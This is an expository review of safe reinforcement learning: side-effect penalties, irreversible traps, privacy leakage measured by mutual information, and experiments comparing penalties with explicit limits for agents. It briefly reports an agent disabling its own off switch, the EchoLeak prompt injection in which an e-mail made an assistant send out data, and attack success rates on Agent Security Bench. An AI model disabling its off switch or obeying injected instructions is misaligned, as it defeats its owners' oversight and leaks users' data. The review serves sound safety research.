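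Doing nothing can cause harm. If a car is on a winding road, doing nothing leads to a crash, so an agent that measures its effects against doing nothing has no reason to avoid spilling coffee on the seats, because the crash would have ruined them anyway. An office assistant halfway through moving a database might face a similar problem.

It is also unclear how much these experiments show about using the penalties in practice. For each penalty and each test, Krakovna and colleagues tried values of β from 0.1 to 300 and kept the one that gave the best true performance, which the agent could not see. This is a fair way to compare penalties in a laboratory, but a designer with an incomplete reward can't measure true performance to tune β.

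### Keeping other goals attainable

The column with one goal per file in the table above uses the idea behind attainable utility preservation, the method that Turner and colleagues introduced. The designer chooses several auxiliary rewards, and the agent loses points when an action changes how well it could pursue them. With positive auxiliary rewards, one version gives the agent

R(s, a) − λ × Σᵢ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, a₀)| / Σᵢ Qᵢ(s, a₀)

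Qᵢ(s, a) is the best return on auxiliary reward i after taking action a, and a₀ is a baseline action such as doing nothing.

In the folder example, suppose one auxiliary goal requires the folder and another requires only e-mail, and each is worth 10 if the assistant does nothing. Deleting the folder reduces the first value to 0 and leaves the second unchanged, so the penalty is λ × 10/20. The assistant keeps the folder if λ is greater than 2, even though its main reward gives the folder no value. If neither auxiliary goal requires the folder, the penalty doesn't protect it, however large λ is.

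The auxiliary goals may not need to be carefully chosen. Turner's later thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), reports that randomly generated ones were enough to produce cautious and effective behaviour on small grids, where the method compared favourably with one that preserves reachability. This suggests that a designer can protect options without knowing which will matter, though doing so may be easier on a grid, where a random reward can give a value to every state, than on a computer with thousands of files.

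The method also penalises gains. If the assistant installs a backup service, it loses points for becoming better able to pursue many goals. Krakovna and colleagues note that penalising every change can get in the way of desirable ones. But in a test where the agent could disable its own off switch, it did so when the penalty covered only losses, measured against a baseline in which the agent never acts. Penalising gains as well prevented this.

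The designer must still set λ. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) proposes adjusting it during use, with a guaranteed limit on the long-run rate of undesirable outcomes. As with the changing penalties described earlier, this guarantee still allows early failures, which may matter most when harm is irreversible.

Krakovna also took part in a project that starts from future tasks. *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (2020) adds a reward for remaining able to do whatever the owner might ask next. In its simplest form, this reward is proportional to

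Σᵢ F(i) Vᵢ(s)

where F(i) is the probability of future task i and Vᵢ(s) is how well the agent could perform it from state s. A future task that needs the folder, with a probability of 0.3 and a value of 10, restores exactly the 3 points that the incomplete reward left out. The full method also compares the agent with a baseline, and the paper's main theoretical claim is that this gives the agent no incentive to interfere with changes it did not cause. Extending that claim to environments with chance events remains an open problem, as does the choice of F. If the designer gives the folder task a probability of zero, the assistant deletes the folder.

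### Damage that depends on the whole run

Some actions are harmless once but harmful when repeated. If a file has three copies, the assistant can delete any two without losing the contents, but deleting the third is irreversible. A state that records only "asked to delete a copy" is the same for all three deletions.

Srivastava, Saisubramanian and colleagues study this problem in *Planning and Learning for Non-markovian Negative Side Effects Using Finite State Controllers*, using the example of a self-driving car that splashes pedestrians when it drives fast through puddles. Its passengers may tolerate this occasionally but not all the time. The car's state contains what it needs for navigation, but its designers did not think to include a count of puddles.

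In their method, people first judge the severity of the side effects in a sample of complete runs. The system then learns a finite state controller, a small memory with a fixed number of settings. Its setting changes after each relevant event and predicts the severity at the end of the run. Finally, a planner solves a constrained MDP whose states are pairs (u, s) of the memory setting u and the original state s. The owner specifies how often each kind of side effect may occur and how much of the original reward the car may give up to avoid it.

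The combined model is again an augmented state, so a Markov decision process can represent these side effects too. The controller adds a way to learn what to remember. Srivastava and colleagues report that their approach outperformed the previous best method in two test domains, using limited data. They argue that adding every possibly relevant detail to the state by hand could make the main task too hard to plan.

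The controller can still learn only from the high-level features that the designer thought to list, such as "puddle" and "high speed". A small memory can also only approximate some rules. In one example, a side effect counts as mild if the car drives fast through puddles for more than a quarter of its journey, and no fixed number of settings can track that share exactly on journeys of every length. For permanent damage, the sample also has to include runs in which the damage occurred. A simulator can provide these safely, but only if someone has already built the damage into it.

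### Traps that a learner cannot test safely

A learner faces a harder problem when nobody can tell it which actions are irreversible. Suppose the assistant finds two commands with meaningless names. One starts a useful service that earns 1 point per step from then on, and the other wipes the disk, after which the assistant earns nothing. The assistant can't tell them apart without trying one, so more time does not help, and whichever it tries first could be the one that wipes the disk.

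This is why the usual guarantees for exploration need ergodicity, and why methods without that assumption begin with some knowledge. Moldovan and Abbeel let their rover see the heights of nearby ground before it moves, and they consider it critical for safety that an agent can learn about an action before taking it. *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes* (2016) obtains similar guarantees with less computation, but the agent must start from a set of states known to be safe, which it then expands cautiously. An assistant that runs on a language model may have read the documentation for a command, so it can start with more knowledge than a rover, but it lacks this advantage with a script that a colleague wrote last week.

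Advice is another source of knowledge. The adviser does not have to know the best plan, only which commands to avoid. Let the assistant consider the two commands equally likely to be the harmful one, and let idling earn 0.4 points per step. With a discount factor of 0.95, its choices are worth:

| Choice | Expected return |
|---|---|
| Idle forever | 8 |
| Try one command at random | 10 |
| Pay 1 point to ask, then use the right command at the next step | 18 |

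An assistant that maximises expected return will run a command with a 50 per cent chance of wiping the disk if it can't ask first. If it can ask, it does, and the ordinary Bellman equation gives this answer once the state includes the assistant's beliefs. But if those beliefs put a command's chance of wiping the disk below 10 per cent, the assistant expects more than 18 points from trying it and goes ahead without asking. If losing the disk would harm the owner by more than the points the assistant stops earning, the reward or a separate limit has to account for that harm before the assistant chooses.

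## Privacy leakage

A privacy leak may change nothing in the agent's environment, because the harm lies in what somebody else now knows. Deleting a file, by contrast, changes the state of the disk, so a model can at least represent the loss.

Suppose there is an even chance that one of the office's clients is about to sell its business, and the assistant knows whether it is. The assistant books one of two meeting rooms for the client on a calendar that a competitor can read. If it always books room 1 when there is a sale and room 2 when there isn't, a competitor who has noticed the pattern can tell from the calendar whether there is a sale. If the assistant flips a coin to choose the room, the competitor learns nothing about the sale. Under both policies, the assistant can book room 1 when there is a sale. How much that booking reveals depends on what the assistant would have done without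 a sale, so leakage is a property of the whole policy.

Of the three risks Su and colleagues name, leakage therefore fits worst into their constrained MDP, where each cost depends on a single state and action.

### Measuring what an observer learns

The usual measure of leakage is mutual information. For a secret S and an action A, it is

I(S; A) = Σₛ,ₐ P(s, a) log₂ [P(s, a) / (P(s) P(a))]

The result is in bits, where one bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question with even odds. If the action is independent of the secret, P(s, a) equals P(s) × P(a), so every logarithm is zero and the leakage is zero.

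Cundy and Ermon (2020), in *Privacy-Constrained Policies via Mutual Information Regularized Policy Gradients*, limit mutual information at each step. They imagine an observer who knows the policy and the environment perfectly and has unlimited computing power, but sees only one action. Mutual information measures how much this observer learns on average. An observer with less data or a slower computer cannot learn more from the same action.

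### A secret bit and two rooms

The table compares three policies by how often each pair of secret and booking occurs. The secret is 1 for a sale and 0 for no sale, and the booking is 1 for room 1 and 0 for room 2.

| Policy | 0, 0 | 0, 1 | 1, 0 | 1, 1 | Leakage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copy the bit | ½ | 0 | 0 | ½ | 1 bit |
| Invert the bit | 0 | ½ | ½ | 0 | 1 bit |
| Flip a coin | ¼ | ¼ | ¼ | ¼ | 0 bits |

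For the copying policy, the two pairs that occur each contribute ½ × log₂(½ ÷ ¼) = ½ to the sum, for a total of one bit. For the coin flip, every term is ¼ × log₂(¼ ÷ ¼) = 0.

Each entry for the coin flip is the average of the two entries above it. Since expected return is linear in these shares, every reward R(s, a) gives

J(coin) = ½ J(copy) + ½ J(invert)

An average can't exceed the larger of its two parts, so no reward can make the coin flip better than both leaking policies. Any reward that makes the coin flip optimal also makes both of them optimal. Adding a record of the past to the state would not help, just as it would not help with the office's limit on average cost.

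Always booking room 1 also leaks nothing, and a reward of one point for room 1 makes that policy the best. An owner who doesn't care which room the client gets can therefore prevent the leak with an ordinary reward. But the owner cannot write a reward that ranks policies by how little they reveal and leaves the assistant free to choose the most useful of those that reveal little.

### Budgets for the secret bit

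The coin flip's expected cost is likewise the average of the expected costs of copying and inverting. Under any single cost function, if the coin flip is within the budget, at least one of the other two is as well. Suppose the owner assigns a cost of 1 to booking room 1 during a sale and sets the budget at 0.25. The coin flip has an expected cost of exactly 0.25 and copying has one of 0.5, but inverting has an expected cost of 0 and reveals the whole secret.

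Two cost functions do. Let the first charge one unit when the booking matches the bit and the second charge one unit when it differs, each with a budget of one half. If p₁ is the chance of room 1 when there is a sale and p₀ the chance when there isn't, then

P(match) = ½ + ½(p₁ − p₀)

Together, the two budgets force this probability to equal one half, which requires p₁ = p₀, so the booking is independent of the sale. In this example, the budgets exclude every policy that leaks and allow every policy that doesn't.

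Su and colleagues allow any number of costs, so their model can express this ban. But neither cost measures a harm, since a matching booking is no worse than any other. The designer has to work out what the observer could infer and then choose costs that prevent it. The right costs also depend on how likely a sale is. If the chance is only 10 per cent, always booking room 2 leaks nothing, but it matches the bit 90 per cent of the time and breaks the first budget, so the designer would have to reweight the costs.

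A limit that tolerates some leakage is harder to express. Suppose the owner allows 0.1 bits:

| Room 1 if no sale | Room 1 if sale | Share of matches | Leakage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 31.6% | 68.4% | 68.4% | 0.10 bits |
| 0% | 36.8% | 68.4% | 0.21 bits |
| 0% | 18.6% | 59.3% | 0.10 bits |

A budget of 68.4 per cent on matches allows the second policy, which leaks twice the allowance. Lowering the budget to 59.3 per cent excludes that policy, but it also excludes the first one, which was acceptable. The policies that leak at most 0.1 bits form a region with a curved edge, while each budget on an expected cost sets a straight boundary. Adding budgets approximates the curve more closely, but no finite number matches it exactly. The region is convex here, so methods that handle convex goals by repeatedly changing the reward could handle this limit.

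Even that fails if the agent can influence the secret. Suppose the assistant picks the day of a confidential meeting and then publicly books a room. One plan is always Monday and room 1, and another is always Tuesday and room 2. Both have zero mutual information, because an observer who knows the plan already knows the day without seeing the room. An assistant that flips a coin to choose between the two plans leaks one bit. As with the owner who wanted a predictable assistant, no set of expected budgets can allow both plans but rule out the coin flip between them. The example also shows a weakness of mutual information, which measures only what the action adds to the observer's knowledge. If the plan is predictable, the observer can work out the day even before the assistant acts.

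### Why no single run shows the leak

Computer security researchers had met the same difficulty with rules about information flow. *Hyperproperties* (Clarkson and Schneider, 2009) models a system as the set of its possible runs. Some rules, which the paper calls trace properties, can be checked on each run separately, such as "never write to the network after reading a file". A hyperproperty is a test on the whole set of runs, such as noninterference, which requires that the commands of users with access to secrets make no difference to what other users see.

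A system that may output 0, 1 or the value of a secret bit satisfies the rule that the possible outputs are independent of the secret. A second system that always outputs the secret bit breaks the rule, even though the first system could have produced any of its runs. Removing runs from a system can never break a trace property, but it can break a hyperproperty such as this rule. The same thing happens if a planner replaces the assistant's coin flip with a deterministic policy that copies the secret, because copying keeps only two of the coin flip's four possible runs.

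A limit on average response time over all runs and the office's limit of 0.2 on average cost are also hyperproperties, yet a constrained MDP handles averages easily. It has trouble with leakage because mutual information is not linear in the occupancies.

A shield that monitors one run at a time cannot enforce any hyperproperty of this kind, but the designer can sometimes give it two runs to monitor. Clarkson and Schneider prove that if at most k partial runs are enough to demonstrate a breach, the rule becomes an ordinary safety rule for k copies of the system running side by side. A designer could simulate the assistant twice, with and without a sale, and check that the calendar is the same both times. Finkbeiner's *Temporal Hyperproperties* surveys HyperLTL, a logic that extends temporal logic so that one formula can compare several runs.

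This two-copy check would reject the coin flip, because two runs of it can differ even when the secret is the same. Looser rules accept random behaviour by comparing only which outputs are possible, but they can also accept large leaks. For example, an assistant that copies the bit 98 per cent of the time and inverts it otherwise passes because it might book either room whatever the bit is, yet it leaks 0.86 bits.

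The file rule is a practical compromise because an ordinary shield can enforce it. However, it blocks a lot of useful work and can still leak information. If the assistant opens the client's file only when there is a sale, an outsider may be able to infer the sale from the assistant's silence afterwards.

### Hiding the secret from the agent

Withholding the secret from the assistant does not prevent leakage if the assistant can see something correlated with it, as Cundy and Ermon point out. Their example is software that assigns shifts and cannot see employees' medical records but can see their availability, which may depend on their health. In the office example, suppose the client's calendar is full 90 per cent of the time when there is a sale and 10 per cent of the time otherwise. An assistant that does not know about the sale and books room 1 whenever the calendar is full leaks 0.53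 bits.

An agent that knows the secret can sometimes protect it better than one that doesn't, by making the secret irrelevant to its later actions. For example, the shift software could buy equipment that lets employees work regardless of their medical conditions, so that its assignments no longer need to depend on those conditions.

To train such an agent, Cundy and Ermon subtract a weighted leakage term from the reward and adjust the weight as in other constrained problems. For an action a and a secret u, the term is

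log q(u | a) − log q(u)

where q(u) is the probability the observer gives to the secret beforehand and q(u | a) the probability after seeing the action. If the assistant matches the bit 75 per cent of the time, a matching booking raises the observer's probability from 0.5 to 0.75 and counts as 0.585 bits. A booking that doesn't match misleads the observer and counts as −1. The average is 0.19 bits, and the penalty pushes the assistant back towards the coin flip, where every booking counts as zero. The same booking thus has a different price under each policy. Cundy and Ermon describe the term as "distribution-dependent (unlike the reward)".

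In practice nobody knows these probabilities exactly, so a second model learns to predict the secret from the agent's actions. If that model is weak, it will probably underestimate the leakage, and the agent may learn to exploit the model's errors instead of hiding the secret. Cundy and Ermon report that their method found the best private policy in a small environment. It also hid the sensitive variable in a simulated control task and in a welfare-allocation problem based on census data.

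Their basic limit covers one action at a time, which may be too weak. Suppose the assistant picks the client's first room by coin flip, then books the same room again if there is a sale and the other room if there isn't. Each booking by itself leaks nothing, but the pair reveals everything. Cundy and Ermon accordingly compare four observers:

I(one action; current secret) ≤ I(all actions; current secret) ≤ I(all actions; all secrets) ≤ I(all actions and non-sensitive states; all secrets)

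A limit on the last quantity covers all four but restricts the agent most. The owner has to decide which observers to assume before setting a numerical limit.

### The observer's belief as part of the state

An MDP can represent leakage if the designer redefines its states and actions. Li, Khisti and Mahajan (2015) do this for household electricity in *Information-Theoretic Privacy for Smart Metering Systems with a Rechargeable Battery*. A smart meter reports how much power a home draws from the grid, which can reveal what the occupants are doing. A battery can disguise the pattern by charging at some times and supplying the home at others. The aim is to choose how much power to draw from the grid so that the readings reveal as little as possible about the home's demand.

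In Li, Khisti and Mahajan's smallest example, the home's demand at each step is 0 or 1 with equal chance, and the battery holds 0 or 1 unit. Drawing exactly what the home needs leaks 1 bit per step. Another policy ignores the demand and draws 1 unit when the battery is empty and none when it is full. This also leaks almost 1 bit per step, because the readings reveal the battery's state. Two readings of 1 in a row show that the battery was empty both times, so the home must have used the first unit. The best policy flips a coin whenever the battery leaves it a choice, and leaks half a bit per step. They stress that deterministic policies are not enough in general.

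They note that total leakage is not a sum of costs on states and actions, which is the form an MDP needs. Their repair has two parts:

- The state becomes the observer's belief, meaning the probability that someone who has seen all the readings so far would give to each combination of demand and battery charge.
- The action becomes a whole table of probabilities, which specifies how likely each draw is for each combination of demand and charge.

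The leakage at each step then depends only on the current belief and the chosen table, and the total leakage is the sum of these amounts, so the problem is again an ordinary MDP.

With the repair, the impossibility result no longer holds in the two-room example. The state is the competitor's belief, which starts at one half. "Copy", "invert" and "flip a coin" are now separate actions, with leakage penalties of 1, 1 and 0 bits. Before the repair, the coin flip was a mixture of other choices, so its score had to be their average. As a separate action, it can have any score the designer gives it. So the strongest reading of "cannot encode" is false for leakage too.

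The enlarged problem is harder to solve because beliefs and tables of probabilities vary continuously. Li, Khisti and Mahajan say it has no exact solution in general, though approximate methods exist. They find an exact solution when the demand at each step is independent of the past, and the readings it produces have the same statistics as the demand of an ordinary home. With six appliances that are each on half the time, a home without a battery would leak about 2.33 bits per step. A battery that holds the power of five appliances reduces this to 0.46 bits, and one that holds the power of six to 0.38.

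The guarantee depends on modelling the right observer. *Smart Meter Privacy with Renewable Energy and a Finite Capacity Battery* (2016) covers a home with its own renewable supply, including the case where the utility does not know how much the supply produces. *Privacy-cost trade-off in a smart meter system with a renewable energy source* (2019) weighs leakage against the cost of electricity, and calculates leakage to an observer who does know the production. The two observers form different beliefs from the same readings. Calculating leakage to a neighbour who can see whether the lights are on would require a third model.

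### Adding up privacy loss

Differential privacy avoids modelling the observer's belief. It requires that a randomised procedure give similar results for any two databases that differ in one entry. If M is the procedure and x and x′ are the databases, then for every set O of possible outputs

P(M(x) ∈ O) ≤ e^ε P(M(x′) ∈ O) + δ

A smaller ε means more privacy, and δ allows a small probability of failure. Suppose the assistant tells an outside analyst how many clients pay late, after adding random noise with an average size of 10. This gives ε = 0.1 and δ = 0, so changing one client's entry changes the probability of any answer by at most about 10.5 per cent.

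The privacy losses of successive answers add up, which makes a budget possible. *Privacy Odometers and Filters* (Rogers, Roth and colleagues, 2016) studies the case where the analyst decides along the way how many questions to ask and how much privacy to give up for each. A privacy odometer reports an upper bound on the loss so far. A privacy filter stops the process before the loss exceeds a preset budget. For the simplest bound, Rogers and colleagues prove that adding up the values of ε is enough for both. With a budget of 1, the assistant can give ten answers at ε = 0.1 each and must refuse the eleventh. The running total works like the earlier counter for database calls, except that it tracks privacy loss.

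Simple addition overstates the loss in long sequences. For 100 answers at 0.1 each, it gives 10, while a more advanced theorem gives about 6.3 with a failure probability of one in a million. That theorem assumes that the number of answers and their ε values are fixed beforehand. Rogers and colleagues show that its bound can be invalid if the values are chosen along the way. Their filter gives a bound close to the advanced theorem's. They also prove that an odometer sometimes has to be looser than a filter, because its bound must hold at every moment without a preset budget. *DDUO* (2021), a tool that checks programs for differential privacy as they run, uses such filters and odometers. According to the paper, choosing the values along the way does not loosen the bound given by simple addition.

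The guarantee holds whatever the observer already knows and however much computing power they have. It also covers rare secrets, whose exposure can have little effect on average leakage. If one client in a thousand is secretly insolvent, a policy that always reveals which clients are insolvent leaks an average of only about 0.011 bits per client, so a limit of 0.02 bits would allow it. Under differential privacy with δ = 0, the privacy loss would be infinite, exceeding any finite budget.

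In exchange, differential privacy makes demands that an office assistant can seldom meet:

- Every answer must itself be differentially private. Noise is acceptable in a count of late payers, but an e-mail to a client has to contain the client's real name and real figures.
- The choice of the next question may depend on earlier answers, but not directly on the data. An assistant that has read the files and then decides which noisy count to publish can leak through the decision.
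- The basic protection covers one entry. If 50 documents mention the sale, the bound for hiding it is 50 times as large.

Su and colleagues' format can therefore express a privacy limit when each action is a randomised procedure with a proven ε. The per-step cost is then an upper bound on the privacy loss at that step, and the budget limits the total. This doesn't show that anyone can assign a suitable number to actions such as "send e-mail" or "book room 1".

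### Leakage from language-model agents

Most known leaks from language-model agents are cruder than a pattern of room bookings from which a competitor could infer a secret. Qi and colleagues cite EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that became public in 2025 and has since been patched. An attacker could send an e-mail that the assistant would treat as instructions, and the assistant could then send out sensitive data without the user clicking on anything.

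Such leaks need not appear in the agent's final answer. In *Safe Multi-Agent Behavior Must Be Maintained, Not Merely Asserted*, Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) discuss systems in which several language-model agents share a task. They cite AgentLeak, a benchmark in which private information often escaped through messages between agents, shared memory and the text that agents pass to tools. An audit of the final answer alone misses these leaks. When Li, Ma and colleagues replayed AgentLeak cases, filtering the output could make the answers look safe while the internal channels stayed exposed. Checks at each transfer made the violations visible and gave the system a chance to stop them. Cundy and Ermon's distinction between observers applies here, because an owner who tests one channel has set a limit for an observer who sees only that channel.

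One cause of leakage is that an agent can leave out a rule such as "do not disclose" when it summarises its instructions for a second agent. Li, Ma and colleagues propose keeping such rules outside the conversation as signed records, labelling sensitive data, and checking the labels and any remaining budget before data passes through a channel. If a coding agent tries to put a company's private source code into an external search, the check blocks the call. They admit that the strongest form of their guarantee needs a reliable way to determine what each action does, and they recommend a sandbox or human review when the effect is uncertain.

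Labels of this kind track confidential content, and the room bookings contain none. "Room 1, Tuesday, 10 o'clock" would pass any search for confidential text. A strict system could label everything the assistant does after reading the client's file, but it would then have to block the booking altogether, much like the rule against network writes. To detect the pattern, a tester could run the same task many times with and without a sale and train a model to guess from the calendar whether there was a sale. If the guesses are right 75 per cent of the time, the assistant leaks at least 0.19 bits. Guesses no better than chance would not rule out a leak, since a better model might still find the pattern.

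Li, Ma and colleagues also outline a way to train agents against leakage. The agent would learn only from runs that followed the rules on data flow, authority and record-keeping, and would maximise usefulness among those runs. They argue that a penalty in the reward comes too late if the rule has already dropped out of the agent's context. They present the scheme as a blueprint, not a complete learning algorithm. The scheme also accepts or rejects each run separately, so an agent that encoded the secret in its choice of room could pass every time. Training against that kind of leak would need something like Cundy and Ermon's penalty. Estimating that penalty takes many runs, and the estimate has to be updated whenever the policy changes.

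## What experiments show about penalties and explicit limits

Once a developer can measure leakage, irreversible damage or resource use, they can subtract it from the reward with a fixed weight or set a limit on it. In theory, the choice hardly affects the best policy when the limit is zero and the environment is known and finite, because any large enough penalty works. It matters much more when the limit is above zero. To test whether it matters in training, an experimenter would train one agent with each method, using the same measurements and tuning effort, then compare their rewards and the share of runs that exceed the limit. Few published experiments come close to this.

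### Robots and video-game characters

Ray, Achiam and Amodei (2019) introduced the Safety Gym environments in *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. A simulated robot has to reach a goal, press a button or push a box while avoiding hazards. Ray et al. trained some agents on the reward alone and others with a limit of 25 unsafe steps per 1,000-step episode, using three random seeds. Agents with an adjustable penalty weight kept their average number of unsafe steps close to the limit but earned less reward. Agents trained with constrained policy optimisation, an algorithm designed for problems with such limits, often exceeded it. The agents without a limit had no penalty either, so the results give little evidence of how a limit compares with a well-tuned penalty.

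Roy, Girgis and colleagues (2021) came closer to the missing comparison between penalties and explicit limits in *Direct Behavior Specification via Constrained Reinforcement Learning*. They trained video-game characters to reach a target while obeying rules such as staying out of lava. They first tried a grid of fixed penalty weights. As the number of rules grew, fewer of the weight settings produced an agent that both obeyed the rules and reached the target. They then limited the share of steps on which the agent could break each rule, and let the training procedure adjust the weights. This produced acceptable agents without a search over penalties.

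The adjustable method mainly saves work here. A fine enough grid may include a good set of penalties, but testing every combination of ten candidate weights for each of three rules means training 1,000 agents. The adjustable method also has settings to choose, such as how fast the weights change, but it lets the developer state the limits directly.

Later work has also changed what the limit applies to. Moghimi and Ávila Pires compared two driving agents that would both meet a limit on average cost, although one went over budget far more often than the other.

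### Penalties and limits for a simulated tutor

*MC-CPO* (Olukola and Rahimi, 2026) compares penalties and budgets for software that chooses what a student studies next. The reward measures engagement, which the software can raise without teaching anything. Three costs represent slow progress, low mental effort and engagement without learning. MC-CPO gives each cost a budget and adjusts a penalty weight for it during training. It also blocks each topic until the student has mastered its prerequisites.

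The main simulation has 15 topics and 100 steps per episode. These are averages over ten training runs:

| Training method | Engagement | Slow progress | Low effort | Engagement without learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward only | 34.64 | 0.917 | 19.02 | 27.14 |
| Fixed penalties | 34.64 | 0.917 | 19.02 | 27.14 |
| MC-CPO | 32.73 | 0.871 | 9.69 | 23.14 |

The fixed penalties appear to have had no effect. Olukola and Rahimi attribute this to a basic limitation of linear penalties, but their figures suggest another explanation. The penalised reward subtracts 0.5 points per unit of slow progress and 1 point per unit of engagement without learning. Compared with the agent in the second row, which was trained on this reward, MC-CPO loses 1.9 points of engagement but incurs about 4.0 fewer points of penalty. MC-CPO's policy therefore scores higher on the penalised reward, as the designers wanted.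 Either the training procedure failed to find this better policy, or a software fault kept the penalty from working.

The comparison is uneven in other ways too. The fixed penalties leave out low effort, the cost that MC-CPO reduces most. MC-CPO also blocks topics during training, and the table doesn't show how much of the improvement comes from the blocking and how much from the budgets. The blocking probably accounts for much of it, because the budgets in this simulation were 1.02 times the costs of the agent trained only on reward, so that agent would have met them on average.

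A larger simulation with 25 topics tested five weights from 0.05 to 5.0, again with ten runs. All five gave the same engagement, 34.79, and the same score on a combined measure of engagement and cost. The explanation given is that the weight multiplied the student's gain in mastery, which was close to zero at every step. This bonus therefore gave the agent little to learn from at any weight, so the result is not strong evidence against penalties. A penalty for engagement without learning would apply far more often, and the sweep as explained did not vary that penalty.

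In the paper's smallest test, an agent chooses once between a forbidden action worth 1 point and a permitted action worth 0.6. The limit is a ban, so any penalty above 0.4 makes the permitted action better, and a weight of 0.5 on the forbidden action's cost would be enough. MC-CPO learned to take the permitted action almost every time. The test would have been a fair comparison with a penalised agent, which Olukola and Rahimi list among the methods but leave out of their results tables.

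MC-CPO did not always meet its own limits either. With 25 topics, it met all three budgets in eight runs out of ten. In two other environments, which Olukola and Rahimi built from the records of real online students, it met them in two runs out of ten in the first and in none in the second. They had set those budgets at 90 per cent of the costs of the agent trained only on reward and allowed a 10 per cent overrun, so a run could pass with costs just 1 per cent below that agent's. The first of these environments is also doubtful as separate evidence, because its figures for the comparison methods match those from the 15-topic simulation even though it has only 14 topics.

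### Penalties for particular actions

Li and Shi (2026) report success with penalties in *RLVP*. Their motivating case is an agent that makes phone calls for a customer and must not call outside business hours or skip a bank's identity checks. Li works at Pine AI, which offers such an agent. The experiments use simulated customer-service and system-administration tasks, a benchmark of shell commands, a theorem prover and software repair, but no phone calls.

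The training procedure uses fixed rules to check each action against the state before it. It penalises the words in any action that breaks a rule, and gives a small credit for any action that meets an outstanding requirement. The agent still receives a reward for finishing the task. On the simulated tasks, agents trained only on the outcome broke a rule in nearly every episode, whereas agents trained with the full method broke almost no rules and still completed most tasks.

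The shell benchmark, TerminalBench, is a harder test because the commands run on a real file system. The averages over five training runs of a small model were:

| Training method | Violations per episode | Tasks completed | Productive actions per episode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome only | 3.71 | 12.2% | About 4 |
| Outcome and penalties | 0.66 | 9.7% | About 13 |

The fall in violations is large compared with the variation between runs, and the agent did not achieve it by doing less. But the model completes so few tasks with either method that the results give little evidence of how much the penalty reduces useful work. An average of 0.66 violations per episode would also be far too high for an owner who wanted no destructive commands at all. Li and Shi did not test an agent with an explicit budget or report results for a range of penalty sizes, so the experiment shows that a penalty can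 work better than no penalty, but not whether a limit would work better still.

They claim that rewards for the outcome cannot express rules of this kind. This is true of a reward that depends only on whether the task succeeds, because breaking a rule may not affect success. But an MDP can still penalize violations with an ordinary Markov reward, because these rules depend on the current state and action. The state must record the information needed to check each rule, such as whether the agent has already read a file.

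### Why a penalty can teach an agent to do nothing

The training method compares several attempts at the same task and reinforces those that score above the group's average. Suppose an agent makes four attempts and fails every time. In three of them it runs a forbidden command, which carries a 1-point penalty, and in the fourth it does nothing. The scores are −1, −1, −1 and 0, averaging −0.75. Doing nothing scored 0.75 points above average, so training makes inaction more likely. The reward for success can't counteract this because no attempt succeeded.

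Li and Shi call this the inaction trap. They tested it by training a theorem prover with a penalty for steps that caused an error and no reward for finishing a proof. All three training runs ended with almost no successful proofs, since an agent that attempts nothing makes no errors. Adding a credit for progress rescued one run out of three. Li and Shi recommend that developers always keep the outcome reward, penalise specific actions rather than a lack of progress, give credit for the compliant alternative, and include a few demonstrations of it early in training.

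When the budget is above zero, an adjustable penalty might cause less inaction than a fixed one. Its weight falls once the agent is under budget, so it eventually stops discouraging action, while a fixed penalty continues to do so. With a budget of zero, the agent can never be under budget, so the weight never falls. None of these experiments tests this idea.

How penalties are given to an agent also affects how fast it learns. In one set of file-handling tasks, the agent needed twice as many episodes to learn when the rule scores were added into a single total for the whole attempt as when the same scores were attached to the actions responsible, even though the two objectives were equivalent on paper. This may help explain why penalties look useful in this work and useless in the tutoring simulation.

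### Rewarding attention to a constraint

CARL, a training method for language models that write plans, adds a reward for paying attention to constraints. In BlocksWorld, one of its tests, the model plans how to rearrange a stack of blocks. In TravelPlanner, it plans a trip that has to satisfy conditions such as a spending limit or a type of food. Qi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CARL*, calculate the reward as

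R = R_task + α × D(output with the constraints; output without them)

where R_task is 1 for a valid plan and 0 otherwise, D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence and α is a weight. If removing "spend no more than 1,000 dollars" from the request hardly changes how likely the model is to write the same plan, D is small.

An 8-billion-parameter model trained on R_task alone produced a fully valid plan for 45.0 per cent of 180 test trips. When trained with the extra term as well, it did so for 56.1 per cent, or 20 more trips. On BlocksWorld, its accuracy rose from 73.8 to 77.2 per cent. The main results table gives one figure per model and test, with no range across training runs.

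The extra term measures whether the model is sensitive to the constraint, not whether it obeys it. A model that responded to a limit of 1,000 dollars by planning to spend 5,000 would also be sensitive to it. R_task has to steer the model toward obeying the limit, and it already gives no points to an invalid plan, so CARL doesn't add a limit that the original reward lacked. The extra term gives the model more to learn from, especially when most of its plans fail and R_task is nearly always zero.

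This study does report results for several values of the weight α. On BlocksWorld, accuracy was highest at α = 0.002, still above the baseline at 0.005, and far below it at 0.01. A developer therefore has some room for error, but a weight five times the best setting was harmful.

Even after this training, 44 per cent of the travel plans broke at least one condition. Qi and colleagues also cite a system in which GPT-4 translates the request for an external solver, which then searches for a plan that satisfies all the conditions. It produced valid plans 93.3 per cent of the time, although in a different test mode where it also had to gather the travel information. It took an average of 245 seconds per request, against 10 for CARL. The result also depends heavily on which language model translates the request. When Mistral Large, which Qi and colleagues consider equally capable, replaced GPT-4,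 the success rate fell to 66.7 per cent.

### A budget for the worst outcomes

*Tail-risk-aware Agent Safety* (Pan, Tian and colleagues, 2026) describes a system, TAS, that sets a cost limit while the agent is in use and doesn't change its training. The agent's state includes the total cost so far, much like the earlier budget counter. Before each step, the system generates 200 possible outputs for the proposed action, estimates their costs and averages roughly the worst 5 per cent, with slightly more weight on the very worst. If the result exceeds the remaining budget, the system rejects the action and asks for another. After repeated rejections, it stops with a safe reply.

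Suppose 195 of the 200 outputs cost 1 unit and the other five cost 50. The ordinary average is about 2.2, within a budget of 20. The average of the worst outputs is about 24, so TAS blocks the action.

Pan and colleagues tested this on Agent Security Bench, where attackers try to make an agent perform harmful actions. For attacks written directly into the prompt, the share that succeeded was:

| Model | Worst outcomes | Ordinary average | No budget |
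|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 43.5% | 69.8% | 87.8% |
| GPT-4o | 40.4% | 71.8% | 73.3% |
| GPT-5.2 | 48.4% | 77.8% | 81.3% |

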